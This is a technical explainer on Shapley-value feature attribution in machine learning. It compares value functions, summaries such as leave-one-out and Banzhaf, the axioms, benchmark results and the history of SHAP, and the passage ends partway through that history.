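# Shapley values for feature attribution: explaining a prediction, its loss, or a model's accuracy over a dataset

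## What does a Shapley attribution divide among the features?

A Shapley attribution explains a machine-learning model by giving each of the model's inputs a score. Lloyd Shapley proposed the rule for calculating the scores in the early 1950s, as part of cooperative game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how people who earn something together might share it. In machine learning, the rule instead divides a number that describes the model, such as one of its predictions or the size of its errors, among the inputs. The choice of number determines what the scores mean, and the same input's score can be positive for one choice and negative for another.

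A *model* here is a function $f$ that takes a list of *features* $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ and returns a prediction. The features might be a patient's age and medical history, and the prediction the number of days the patient will stay in hospital. The *label* $y$ is the true outcome, in this example the actual length of the stay. A *loss* $\ell(f(x), y)$ measures how badly the prediction misses the label; a common choice for numerical predictions is the squared error, $(f(x) - y)^2$. An *attribution* is a list of $d$ scores, one per feature, meant to convey how much each feature had to do with the quantity being explained. Capital letters such as $X$ and $Y$ stand for quantities that vary across the data, lower-case letters for particular values, and $\mathbb{E}$ for an average over the data.

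If the model is a short formula, a reader can look at the coefficients. That doesn't work for a large neural network, so many methods remove features and record what changes.

### Removing, recording, summarising

In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) found that 26 existing explanation methods are based on this experiment. They argue that three choices specify any such method: how it removes features, which behaviour of the model it records, and how it summarizes the recordings for a person to read. Any option for one choice can be combined with any option for the other two.

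Most models built for $d$ features can't run on fewer, so the first choice amounts to constructing a substitute $F$ that can handle missing inputs. Let $D$ be the full set of features, $S$ the features that the model may use (called a *coalition* in game theory), and $x_S$ their values. $F(x_S)$ is then the output when only the features in $S$ are available. Covert and colleagues require $F$ to ignore the features outside $S$ completely. Some image methods try to remove a region by blurring it, which doesn't meet this requirement because the blurred image still depends on the region's original pixels.

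The main options, where $\bar S$ denotes the features outside $S$, are these:

- **Fixed values.** Put some neutral value $r$ in place of each missing feature: $F(x_S) = f(x_S, r_{\bar S})$. For an image classifier, the software package *shapiq* (2024) sets the missing patches of the picture to a mean grey.
- **Marginal removal.** Fill the gaps with values from the data, without regard to the features kept, and average the outputs: $F(x_S) = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$.
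- **Conditional removal.** Average over only those values that are plausible given the features kept: $F(x_S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$.
- **Retraining.** Fit a separate model $f_S$ for each coalition and use its prediction, $F(x_S) = f_S(x_S)$.

*InstaSHAP* (2025) describes the first three as the most popular. To see how marginal and conditional removal differ, suppose a hospital model uses a patient's age and whether they draw a pension, and an analyst removes a pensioner's age. Marginal removal averages the model's output over the ages of all patients, so some of the inputs describe teenage pensioners. Conditional removal averages only over the ages of pensioners. Whether the teenage pensioners are a problem depends on whether the analyst wants to learn about the model or the data. When every feature is removed, both rules give the model's average output $\mathbb{E}[f(X)]$, called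 the *baseline prediction*.

The second choice is the *target*, the behaviour to record as features are added and removed. It might be the output $F(x_S)$ or the loss of that output against the label. Together, the removal rule and the target determine a number for every coalition $S$, and the function that maps each coalition to its number is the *value function* $u(S)$.

With 20 features there are $2^{20}$ coalitions, a little over a million, which is too many values to read. The third choice is therefore a *summary technique*. One simple technique, leave-one-out, scores feature $i$ by the change when it alone is missing, $u(D) - u(D \setminus \{i\})$. Another scores a feature by what it adds to the empty coalition, $u(\{i\}) - u(\varnothing)$. Some methods return a small set of influential features instead of scores. The Shapley value is the most popular technique among the 26 methods.

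Other papers group these choices slightly differently. *PolySHAP* (2026), for instance, specifies an explanation by a game and an attribution measure. The game is the value function, so it combines removal and target. The difference isn't substantive, but combining them makes it easy to forget that the target is a choice.

### The Shapley formula

Imagine that the features join the model one at a time, in random order. Each time one joins, the value moves up or down, and the newcomer gets credit for the movement. The Shapley value of a feature is its average credit over all possible orders. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". In symbols, with $P_i^{\pi}$ for the set of features that come before $i$ in the ordering $\pi$:

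$$\phi_i(u) = \frac{1}{d!} \sum_{\pi} \Big[ u(P_i^{\pi} \cup \{i\}) - u(P_i^{\pi}) \Big]$$

Many orderings give feature $i$ the same credit, because only the set of earlier arrivals matters and not their sequence. A particular coalition $S$ arrives just before $i$ in $|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!$ of the $d!$ orderings, where $|S|$ is the number of features in $S$. Grouping the orderings by $S$ gives the subset form, which most papers print:

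$$\phi_i(u) = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!} \Big[ u(S \cup \{i\}) - u(S) \Big]$$

With three features, the weights are $1/3$ for joining an empty coalition, $1/6$ for joining each of the other two features alone, and $1/3$ for joining both together. So each coalition size gets the same total weight, split equally among the coalitions of that size.

Two features are enough to see the whole calculation. Take a model that predicts hospital stays from whether a patient is over 70 and whether the patient has had surgery. Suppose the four kinds of patient are equally common, and the model predicts:

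| | No surgery | Surgery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70 or under | 2 days | 4 days |
| Over 70 | 2 days | 12 days |

The patient in question is over 70 and has had surgery, so the prediction is 12 days. The target is that prediction, and marginal removal gives the value of each coalition:

- With neither feature, the model's average output: $(2 + 2 + 4 + 12)/4 = 5$.
- With age only, the average over the two predictions for patients over 70: $(2 + 12)/2 = 7$.
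- With surgery only, the average over the two predictions for surgical patients: $(4 + 12)/2 = 8$.
- With both features, 12.

If age joins first, it moves the value from 5 to 7 days, a gain of 2. If it joins second, it moves the value from 8 to 12, a gain of 4. Its Shapley value is the average, 3 days. Surgery gains 3 when it joins first and 5 when it joins second, so it gets 4 days. The order matters because age and surgery together raise the value by 7 days, more than the 2 and 3 days they add alone.

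The two scores add up to 7 days, the difference between the baseline prediction of 5 and the prediction of 12. Shapley scores always add up to $u(D) - u(\varnothing)$, because in any single ordering each gain starts from the value where the previous one ended, and averaging over orderings preserves the sum. Game theorists call this property *efficiency*, and it is one of the axioms that together uniquely determine the Shapley value. Leave-one-out would score age at 4 and surgery at 5, a total of 9 days, which is more than the 7-day difference.

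The quantity that a Shapley attribution divides is therefore $u(D) - u(\varnothing)$: the value with every feature minus the value with none.

### The main targets

Now change the target and keep everything else. Suppose the patient in fact goes home after 8 days, and the value of a coalition is minus the squared error of its prediction. (The minus sign makes better predictions worth more.) With neither feature the model predicts 5 days and the value is $-9$. With age only it is $-1$, with surgery only it is 0, and with both it is $-16$. Age improves matters by 8 if it joins first and worsens them by 16 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is $-4$. Surgery improves matters by 9 or worsens them by 15, which averages to $-3$. For the prediction, the scores were $+3$ and $+4$. Both have changed sign, and age has overtaken surgery in size, although the model, the patient and the removal rule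 are all the same. Neither list of scores is wrong. One divides the 7 extra days in the prediction, and the other divides a rise of 7 in the squared error, from 9 to 16. (That both totals have size 7 *is* a coincidence.)

Covert and colleagues catalogue the targets in use. Four of them matter most for Shapley values, and each has a well-known method attached.

| Target | Value of coalition $S$ | What the scores divide | Method |
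| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One prediction | $F(x_S)$ | The prediction minus the baseline prediction | SHAP |
| Loss on one example | $-\ell(F(x_S), y)$ | The fall in loss on that example | LossSHAP |
| Average loss | $-\mathbb{E}[\ell(F(X_S), Y)]$ | The fall in average loss over the data | SAGE |
| Deviation from the full model's output | $-\mathbb{E}[\ell(F(X_S), f(X))]$ | For squared error, the variance of the model's output | Shapley effects |

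SHAP, short for "SHapley Additive exPlanations", is the most familiar of these names. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced it, defining it with conditional removal and offering marginal removal as an approximation for features that are independent of one another. Explaining a prediction also requires choosing which output to explain. A classifier outputs a probability for each possible class, and analysts usually explain the output for one class, sometimes using its log-odds rather than the probability.

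LossSHAP and SAGE both need labels. A positive score means that, on average over the orderings, the feature made the model more accurate, and a negative score means it made the model less accurate. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) says that an explanation with a loss as its target concerns the model's performance rather than its behaviour. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020), which introduced SAGE, writes the value function as the average loss of the baseline prediction minus the average loss with the features in $S$. This differs from the entry in the table only by a constant, and the scores are the same because the Shapley formula uses only differences between the values of coalitions.

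The fourth target has the form of a loss, with the full model's output in place of the label. The scores reward features that bring the restricted output close to the full output, whether or not the full output is accurate. With squared error and conditional removal, the average squared deviation for coalition $S$ equals the variance of $f(X)$ minus the variance of $F(X_S)$, so each feature gets credit for the variance it adds to the restricted output. The statistician Art Owen proposed these scores, called Shapley effects, in 2014. The version for a single input is $-\ell(F(x_S), f(x))$, but the methods that use it mostly select subsets of features rather than compute Shapley values.

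Terms vary a good deal between papers. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (2024) calls the value function for one prediction the "local explanation game", the one for average loss the "global risk game", and the one for variance the "global sensitivity game". Other value functions are possible besides these four. *shapiq* includes one for the model's uncertainty about a prediction, and in principle an analyst can use any number that can be computed with some of the inputs missing.

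### A model with two known faults

A small linear model makes it possible to compare the targets exactly. Let $X_1$, $X_2$, $X_3$ and a noise term $\varepsilon$ be independent, each with a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). The truth is

$$Y = 2X_1 + X_2 + \varepsilon,$$

and the fitted model is

$$f(X) = 2X_1 + 0.5X_2 + X_3.$$

The model handles $X_1$ correctly, gives $X_2$ half the weight it should, and relies on $X_3$, which has no bearing on $Y$. A good explanation of the model's *behaviour* should show that $X_3$ changes the predictions, while one of its *accuracy* should show that $X_3$ makes them less accurate.

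Marginal and conditional removal give the same result here because the features are independent. Knowing $X_1$ gives no information about $X_2$ or $X_3$, so the removed features have the same distribution whether or not we condition on the features kept. Since the model is linear and every feature has mean 0, averaging a feature out deletes its term. With only $X_1$ and $X_3$ available, for example, the output is $2X_1 + X_3$.

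At the input $x = (1, -1, 1)$, the model predicts $2 - 0.5 + 1 = 2.5$. The true average of $Y$ there is $2 - 1 = 1$, so the prediction is too high by 1.5 on average. The baseline prediction is 0, so an attribution of the prediction divides $2.5 - 0 = 2.5$ among the features.

The total to be divided is different for the other targets. With squared error, the baseline prediction has an average loss of $4 + 1 + 1 = 6$ over the whole population. The full model's error is $Y - f(X) = 0.5X_2 - X_3 + \varepsilon$, so its average loss is $0.25 + 1 + 1 = 2.25$, and an attribution of the average loss divides the difference, 3.75. The variance of the model's output is $4 + 0.25 + 1 = 5.25$, and the Shapley effects divide all of it, including the part that comes from $X_3$. For the loss on the single example, the total depends on the label $y$, and therefore on the value of the noise in that example.

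## What does the Shapley value capture that simpler summaries miss?

For a model with 20 features, leave-one-out needs only 21 evaluations. So does *include-one*, which scores a feature by what it adds to the empty coalition. The exact Shapley value needs about a million, one for each coalition. The extra evaluations matter only when a feature's effect depends on which other features are present. Three very small games show what can go wrong without them.

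### Three small games

Suppose a bank's model approves a loan if the applicant has either a high salary or large savings, and one applicant has both. A coalition has value 1 if its features are enough for approval, and 0 otherwise. Leave-one-out gives both features 0, because when either is removed, the other is still enough for approval. Include-one gives each feature 1, for a total of 2, although the approval has a value of only 1. For the Shapley value, whichever feature joins first adds 1 and the other adds 0, so each averages 1/2 over the two possible orders.

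If the bank instead requires both features, removing either one loses the loan, so leave-one-out gives each feature 1. Neither is enough alone, so include-one gives each 0. The Shapley value is again 1/2 for each.

A third model runs three credit checks and approves applicants who pass at least two. Our applicant passes all three. Removing one check still leaves enough for approval, so leave-one-out gives every check a score of 0. Include-one also gives every check 0, because one check alone is never enough. The Shapley value gives each check 1/3, because the second check to join turns a refusal into an approval, and each check comes second in a third of the orderings.

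There is a fourth summary worth knowing, the *Banzhaf value*, which comes from research on voting power in the 1960s. It averages a feature's contribution over all coalitions of the other features and counts every coalition equally:

$$\psi_i(u) = \frac{1}{2^{d-1}} \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \Big[ u(S \cup \{i\}) - u(S) \Big]$$

For each credit check, the other two can form four coalitions (neither, one, the other, both). Adding the check changes the outcome for two of them, so its Banzhaf value is 1/2. The three values add up to 1.5, although there is only one approval to explain.

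| Game | Leave-one-out | Include-one | Banzhaf | Shapley |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Either of two suffices | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Both of two needed | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Any two of three suffice | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

The first two rows also show a limit of the Shapley value. It gives the same scores whether the bank requires both features or accepts either one, so a customer can't tell from them which policy the bank follows. Leave-one-out and include-one scores together would show which it is. The advantage of the Shapley value is that it gives each feature a single score that is nonzero under both policies.

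Redundancy like that of the first bank is common, because features in real data overlap. Covert and colleagues warn that removing features one at a time can give near-zero scores to every feature in a correlated group, even when the group as a whole matters a great deal. The same problem appears when the players aren't features. *MaxShapley* (2025) describes it in search engines that write answers from web sources, where removing either of two sources that supply the same evidence may barely change the answer. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a case in which leave-one-out gave three roles in a team of language-model agents scores of 0, 8 and 0, compared with reference scores of 3, 11 and 0.

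When explaining a loss, even the sign of a feature's score can depend on the summary. For the hospital patient whose stay the model overestimated, include-one gives age and surgery positive scores because each on its own improves on the baseline prediction. Leave-one-out gives both negative scores because adding either one to the other pushes the prediction too high. With only two features, the Shapley value is the average of these two summaries.

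If a feature adds the same amount to every coalition, all four summaries return that amount, so a simpler one is enough. This is true of the linear model's prediction when the features are independent. At the example input, adding $X_3$ raises the output by 1 whichever other features are available.

### Which coalitions count, and how much

The four summaries are all weighted averages of the *marginal contributions* $u(S \cup \{i\}) - u(S)$. Each one is the leave-one-out score of feature $i$ in a model that has only the features in $S \cup \{i\}$. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) describes the Shapley value as a weighted average of leave-one-out scores over all submodels.

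The summaries differ in how much weight they give to coalitions of each size. Leave-one-out puts all its weight on the largest coalition, and include-one puts all its weight on the empty one. The Shapley value gives each size a total weight of $1/d$, while the Banzhaf weights follow a binomial distribution, since most coalitions are of medium size (*Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, 2026). With 20 features, coalitions of 6 to 13 of the other 19 get about 94% of the Banzhaf weight and 40% of the Shapley weight. In *Dimensions of Power*, Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) treat such weights as an assumption about which coalitions are likely or relevant.

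*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) puts these summaries on a single curve. Include each of the other features independently with probability $t$, and let $m_i(t)$ be the average marginal contribution of feature $i$. At $t = 1$ every other feature is present, so $m_i(1)$ is the leave-one-out score. At $t = 0$ none is, which gives include-one. At $t = 1/2$ every coalition is equally likely, which gives Banzhaf. The Shapley value is the area under the whole curve:

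$$\phi_i(u) = \int_0^1 m_i(t)\, dt$$

For the bank that accepts either feature, the curve is $1 - t$, because salary matters only if savings are absent. For the bank that requires both, it is $t$. The area under each curve is 1/2. For the three credit checks, a check matters when exactly one of the other two is present, so the curve is $2t(1 - t)$. This curve is zero at both ends, so leave-one-out and include-one both give the check no credit. It rises to 1/2 in the middle, and the area under it is 1/3.

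The area under the curve can also hide effects that cancel. Suppose two features each raise the value from 0 to 1 alone but cancel each other when both are present. The curve for each feature is $1 - 2t$, and its area is zero. The Shapley and Banzhaf values are therefore both zero, as if the features had no effect, but the two ends of the curve, $+1$ and $-1$, show that they do.

*FairFRESH* (2026) reports a less extreme case from practice, in which the utility of a food-recommendation system is divided among its components. The fairness component had a Shapley value of 0.064 but a Banzhaf value of only 0.007, because it lowered utility in coalitions of some intermediate size and raised it in the smallest and largest ones. *Seeing Through Distractions* (2026) raises a related concern about image classifiers, where a region of an image may support a class when few other regions are visible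 and count against it when most are. A summary that puts nearly all its weight on one of these cases will miss the other. The Shapley value includes both but reports only their net effect.

### The axioms

The usual case for the Shapley value rests on four axioms, of which efficiency is already familiar. For a summary $\phi$:

- **Efficiency.** The scores add up to the quantity being divided: $\sum_{i \in D} \phi_i(u) = u(D) - u(\varnothing)$.
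- **Symmetry.** Two features that contribute equally to every coalition get equal scores. If $u(S \cup \{i\}) = u(S \cup \{j\})$ for every $S$ that contains neither, then $\phi_i(u) = \phi_j(u)$.
- **Dummy.** A feature that never changes the value gets nothing. If $u(S \cup \{i\}) = u(S)$ for every $S$, then $\phi_i(u) = 0$.
- **Additivity.** The scores for a sum of two games are the sums of the scores: $\phi_i(u + u') = \phi_i(u) + \phi_i(u')$. If a prediction is the sum of two models' outputs, for example, one can explain each model and add up the results.

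| Summary | Efficiency | Symmetry | Dummy | Additivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave-one-out | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Include-one | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Banzhaf | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mean when included | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Shapley | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

*Mean when included* is the summary behind RISE, a method for explaining image classifiers. It scores a feature by the average value of the coalitions that contain it, without subtracting the average of those that don't. For example, the bank that accepts either salary or savings might also receive the applicant's shoe size, which doesn't affect its decision. If a coin flip decides whether each feature is in a coalition, three-quarters of the coalitions containing shoe size lead to approval, so shoe size scores 3/4, while salary scores 1.

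Efficiency is the only axiom in the table that separates the Shapley value from leave-one-out, include-one and Banzhaf. The summaries that satisfy the other axioms are *semivalues*, which are weighted averages of marginal contributions in which coalitions of the same size count equally. (*Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact conditions, which are slightly stricter than the last three axioms above.) Efficiency rules out every semivalue except the Shapley value. With three features, a semivalue has three weights: $q_0$ for joining the empty coalition, $q_1$ for joining one particular other feature, and $q_2$ for joining both other features.

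Efficiency requires the three scores to add up to $u(D) - u(\varnothing)$, and this determines the weights. The term $u(\{1\})$ enters feature 1's score with weight $+q_0$, as the value after feature 1 joins, and the scores of features 2 and 3 with weight $-q_1$ each, as the value before they join. The required total doesn't contain $u(\{1\})$, so these three entries must cancel, which gives $q_0 = 2q_1$. The value of a pair enters two scores with weight $+q_1$ and one with weight $-q_2$, so $2q_1 = q_2$ for the same reason. Finally, $u(D)$ enters all three scores with weight $q_2$ and must appear exactly once in the total, so $q_2 = 1/3$. The weights $q_0$, $q_1$ and $q_2$ are therefore 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3, which are the Shapley weights. The same argument works for any number of features and always gives every coalition size the same total weight.

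It also accounts for the 1.5 in the credit-check game. Banzhaf sets all three weights to 1/4, so in the total each pair's value has a coefficient of $2/4 - 1/4 = 1/4$, and $u(D)$ has a coefficient of only 3/4. The three winning pairs together contribute 3/4 and the full set contributes another 3/4, which makes 1.5. So the Banzhaf total depends on how the model behaves with some features missing, even when $u(D)$ and $u(\varnothing)$ stay fixed.

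Efficiency alone doesn't single out the Shapley value. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) explains that averaging marginal contributions over *any* distribution of orderings gives scores with the right total. For instance, always adding salary first gives salary 1 and savings 0 at the bank that accepts either, which breaks symmetry. Splitting the total equally among all features breaks dummy. Rescaling the Banzhaf values to the right total breaks additivity, because the scaling factor changes from game to game. Additivity also rules out the *egalitarian least core*. Among scores with the right total, this method minimises the largest amount by which any coalition's value exceeds its members' combined scores, and breaks ties in favour of the smallest scores overall. Li and colleagues prove that it satisfies efficiency, symmetry and dummy. Only the Shapley value satisfies all four axioms, though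 this doesn't establish that an explanation needs all four.

In place of efficiency, Banzhaf satisfies *2-efficiency*, which means that when two features merge into one, the merged feature's score is the sum of the two old scores. Suppose the bank combines the first two credit checks into a single report that contributes either both passes or neither. The report alone now secures the loan, so it scores 1 under both summaries. The two separate checks also totaled $1/2 + 1/2 = 1$ under Banzhaf, but only $1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3$ under Shapley, so combining them raised their joint Shapley credit by half. This matters to an analyst who can choose whether to treat an address as one feature or four. Covert and colleagues conclude that which property is better may depend on the use.

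### One regression, several summaries

There is another way to arrive at these summaries. Instead of averaging marginal contributions, fit a simple formula to the values of the coalitions. The formula gives every feature a fixed number $b_i$ and predicts a coalition's value by adding up its members' numbers, plus a constant $b_0$. Call this prediction $g(S)$, and let $\pi(S)$ be the weight of coalition $S$ in the fit. Choose the numbers to minimize the weighted squared error:

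$$\sum_{S \subseteq D} \pi(S)\, \big[ u(S) - g(S) \big]^2$$

This is the core of LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a popular method from 2016. LIME evaluates the model on many altered copies of one input, fits an additive formula like this one, and reports the coefficients. It usually adds a penalty that pushes small coefficients to zero, and it gives less weight $\pi(S)$ to altered copies that are farther from the original.

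Without the penalty, the choice of weights decides which summary comes out. Covert and colleagues collect the cases:

- Equal weight on the full set and the coalitions that lack one feature, and zero on the rest, gives leave-one-out.
- Equal weight on the empty coalition and the single features, and zero on the rest, gives include-one.
- Equal weight on every coalition gives Banzhaf.
- The following weights give Shapley:

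$$\pi(S) = \frac{d - 1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\, |S|\, (d - |S|)}$$

The last formula divides by zero for the empty coalition and the full set. Treating these two weights as infinite forces the fit to be exact for both: $b_0 = u(\varnothing)$ and $\sum_i b_i = u(D) - u(\varnothing)$. The second condition is efficiency. For a general fit of this kind, only infinite weights on both guarantee it. Among the other coalitions, the very small and very large ones get the most weight. With 20 features, a coalition of one feature has 48,620 times the weight of any particular coalition of ten.

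In the credit-check example, the Shapley fit is exact for the empty and full coalitions but has a larger total squared error than the Banzhaf fit. It predicts 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 for coalitions of zero, one, two and three checks, where the true values are 0, 0, 1 and 1, so it is off by 1/3 for the other six coalitions. The Banzhaf fit predicts $-1/4$, $1/4$, $3/4$ and $5/4$, so it is off by 1/4 everywhere, and its total squared error is 1/2 against Shapley's 2/3. An analyst who wants the best additive description of all the coalitions should therefore prefer Banzhaf, and one who wants to account for this particular approval should prefer Shapley. *Faith-Shap* (2022) builds on the same regression to score groups of features as well as single ones, and gets a Shapley or Banzhaf version depending on which efficiency axiom it imposes. KernelSHAP, a common program for estimating Shapley values,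 solves the regression on a sample of coalitions.

### The 80-method experiment

Better axioms don't guarantee better explanations, so Covert and colleagues compared methods experimentally. They combined five summaries (leave-one-out, include-one, mean when included, Banzhaf and Shapley) with five or six removal rules on three datasets, each with its own target, for a total of 80 methods, 68 of them new.

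The first was census data with 12 features, from which a tree-based model predicted whether a person earns more than \$50,000 a year. The quantity explained was the predicted probability. For 256 people, the researchers measured the distances between explanations that differed only in their summary. "Mean when included" was far from all the other summaries. Shapley values were close to Banzhaf values, and about as close to leave-one-out and include-one. In the one example printed in full, leave-one-out differs from include-one, Banzhaf and Shapley, possibly because adding the last feature to a nearly complete set changes the prediction little. These distances show when the choice of summary changes the explanation, but not which explanation is better.

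The second dataset, MNIST, consists of small images of handwritten digits, and the methods explained a neural network's loss on individual images. This time the researchers scored the explanations, by ranking the pixels of 100 digits with each method and removing them in order. The *deletion* test removes the most important pixels first, so a good ranking makes the loss rise quickly and a higher score is better. The *insertion* test removes the least important pixels first, so a good ranking keeps the loss low and a lower score is better.

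Both tests require removing pixels, and the researchers tried three methods. They set the pixels to zero, used a *surrogate* (a second network trained to imitate the original when pixels are missing), or used a new classifier trained on images with missing pixels. The table gives the scores of the explanations that were computed with the surrogate.

| Summary | Deletion, surrogate | Insertion, surrogate | Deletion, new classifier | Insertion, new classifier |
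| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave-one-out | 0.426 | 0.044 | 0.300 | 0.051 |
| Include-one | 1.059 | 0.016 | 1.189 | 0.011 |
| Mean when included | 1.716 | 0.032 | 1.418 | 0.035 |
| Banzhaf | 0.864 | 0.033 | 0.651 | 0.037 |
| Shapley | 3.151 | 0.014 | 3.728 | 0.015 |

Shapley did much better than leave-one-out on deletion, scoring 3.151 against 0.426, roughly as we would expect from the small games. Neighbouring pixels share much of the same information, so the surrogate can compensate for a single missing pixel using the rest, and leave-one-out mostly measures noise. The gaps are much smaller on insertion, where include-one beat Shapley with the new classifier, 0.011 to 0.015.

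Shapley had the highest deletion score in only nine of the 15 combinations of five removal rules and three ways of masking. Include-one beat it by 0.638 to 0.466 when the explanations replaced missing pixels with zeros and the test used the surrogate. On insertion, mean-when-included had the lowest score outright in five combinations and Shapley in four, and the two tied in another five, although many of these differences are in the third decimal place.

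The mean when included and the Banzhaf value have deletion scores of 1.716 and 0.864 in the table, which is odd because they must rank the pixels identically if a coin flip decides whether each pixel enters a coalition. In that case, a pixel's mean when included equals the average value of all coalitions plus half the pixel's Banzhaf value. There are too many coalitions of 784 pixels to enumerate, so the experiment estimated these summaries from samples, and the gap presumably comes from how it drew them. The sampling may also explain some of Banzhaf's deficit against Shapley.

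Covert and colleagues caution that the Shapley value may do well because the tests cover coalitions of every size. Removing pixels one at a time produces one coalition of each size, and the Shapley value gives each size equal weight. A test that removed only one or two pixels would favour leave-one-out.

The third dataset held gene measurements from 510 breast cancer patients, and the methods explained the average loss of a logistic regression that classified tumour subtypes from 100 genes. To judge the rankings, the researchers trained new models on the top gene, the top two, and so on up to the top 20, and averaged the losses. Shapley with surrogate removal did best overall, and mean when included did comparably well. Include-one did poorly, possibly because it ignores how genes combine. This test is closer to what a biologist might want, which is a short list of informative genes. It also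 concentrates on small coalitions, so a match between the test and Shapley's weights can't fully explain Shapley's good result here.

### Rankings since then

Deletion and insertion scores depend only on the order of the features, and different summaries often give much the same order. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) notes that Banzhaf values often rank features much as Shapley values do in tree models and are attractive to compute. *Improved Feature Importance Computations for Tree Models* (2021) argued for using Banzhaf values in these models. In *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025), the overlap between a Shapley-based and a Banzhaf-based ranking was 0.97 on two datasets. The minimum, mean and maximum were all 0.97, so the rankings were probably identical and 0.97 was the highest score possible for lists of that length.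 The Shapley-based rankings had an average overlap of only 0.10 and 0.13 with ordinary SHAP rankings. Both are Shapley values, so the difference presumably comes from the value function, and the choice of value function mattered far more here than the choice of summary.

*Stability Bands for Feature Attribution* (2026) found the same kind of agreement in a model of mobile phone prices. SHAP, LIME and the *nucleolus*, a refinement of the least core, ranked the features in the same order, so each scored 0.980 on a deletion test, against 0.666 for random orders. The nucleolus, which does not satisfy additivity, did modestly better in a model of retail orders, scoring 0.412 against 0.390 for SHAP, 0.380 for the Shapley values of explained variance, and 0.325 for random orders.

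Some tests of attribution methods favor one method by design. *FairFRESH* measures how well a component's score correlates with the utility lost when that component alone is missing, and reports 0.763 for Shapley and 0.597 for Banzhaf. That loss is the leave-one-out score, so leave-one-out would get a perfect 1. The result shows that Shapley is closer to leave-one-out than Banzhaf is in that system, which is a narrower finding than faithfulness. Leave-one-out may still be good enough when computation is limited. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), which selects passages of text for a language model to read, found it a reasonable choice in that case, though not the best for accuracy.

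The clearest evidence against Shapley rankings comes from Li and colleagues. They use the basic insertion test, which adds features in ranked order and sums the game's values along the way. If the game were additive, ranking by the fitted coefficients would be optimal. When the additive fit is poor, nothing guarantees this, and they prove that two games can have the same Shapley values but different best orderings. They also give an example of two four-player games, for each of which the Shapley ranking is the best of the 24 possible orderings. When the two games are added together, their Shapley values add too, but the resulting ranking is the worst of the 24 for the combined game. It scores $-30$, while the best ordering scores 0. A random search found this example immediately, and Li and colleagues say that there are many others like it.

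## Why did Shapley values become the usual choice, and do the axioms justify it?

Shapley published his formula in 1953. Its early uses on statistical models measured the importance of overlapping predictors in linear regression, rather than explaining individual predictions. When two predictors carry much the same information, weight can shift between them with little effect on the fit, so the coefficients are a poor guide to importance. An analyst can instead add the predictors one at a time and record how much each raises $R^2$, the share of the label's variance that the regression accounts for. These increases depend on the order in which the predictors are added, and averaging over all orders, as Shapley's formula does, removes that dependence.

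*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) traces this use to a 1980 statistics textbook. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) credits a 1987 article by William Kruskal and a 2001 article by Stan Lipovetsky and Michael Conklin. Lipovetsky and Conklin treated the predictors as players and $R^2$ as the value of a coalition, and refitted the regression for every subset of predictors.

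### From regression to single predictions

Erik Štrumbelj, Igor Kononenko and a colleague applied the formula to single predictions in 2009 by training a separate model for every subset of features. A year later, Štrumbelj and Kononenko avoided retraining by filling in missing features with values drawn uniformly from each feature's range. They also sampled subsets instead of going through them all. Owen introduced Shapley effects in 2014. In 2016, Anupam Datta, Shayak Sen and Yair Zick proposed Quantitative Input Influence, which also explains predictions but draws each missing feature's value separately from that feature's own distribution. By then, researchers had used the formula to divide three different quantities, with four different rules for removing features.

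Lundberg and Lee then argued that the Shapley value was already implicit in methods whose inventors hadn't mentioned it. Their paper covers six: LIME, two methods that pass credit backwards through a neural network (DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation), and three that used Shapley values openly. A shorter forerunner, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), had made a similar case under the name "Expectation Shapley". All six methods give each feature a number and add the numbers up to approximate the prediction. Lundberg and Lee claimed that only one method of this form has three properties:

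- **Local accuracy.** The scores and the baseline add up to the prediction.
- **Missingness.** A feature that is absent from the input gets zero.
- **Consistency.** If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much to every coalition as before, its score doesn't fall.

The one method is the Shapley value. It follows, they wrote, that any other method of this form violates local accuracy, consistency or both.

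The published theorem is missing an assumption. It builds on a 1985 result by the economist Peyton Young, who also assumed symmetry, but Lundberg and Lee claimed that symmetry was redundant. Sundararajan and Najmi give a counterexample using the model $x_1 x_2 x_3$, where every feature is 1 at the input and almost always 0 in the data. If the features are always added in the same order, the last one gets nearly all the credit, yet the scores have all three properties. Restoring the symmetry assumption repairs the theorem, and few people would object to it, so the error does little harm to the case for SHAP.

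### Why SHAP spread

The theorem can't explain why Shapley values became the usual choice when they did, because it had been available for decades, and the papers on Štrumbelj's method and on Quantitative Input Influence had also appealed to axioms. Scores that add up to a meaningful total weren't new either, since DeepLIFT's already summed to the difference between the prediction and a reference output.

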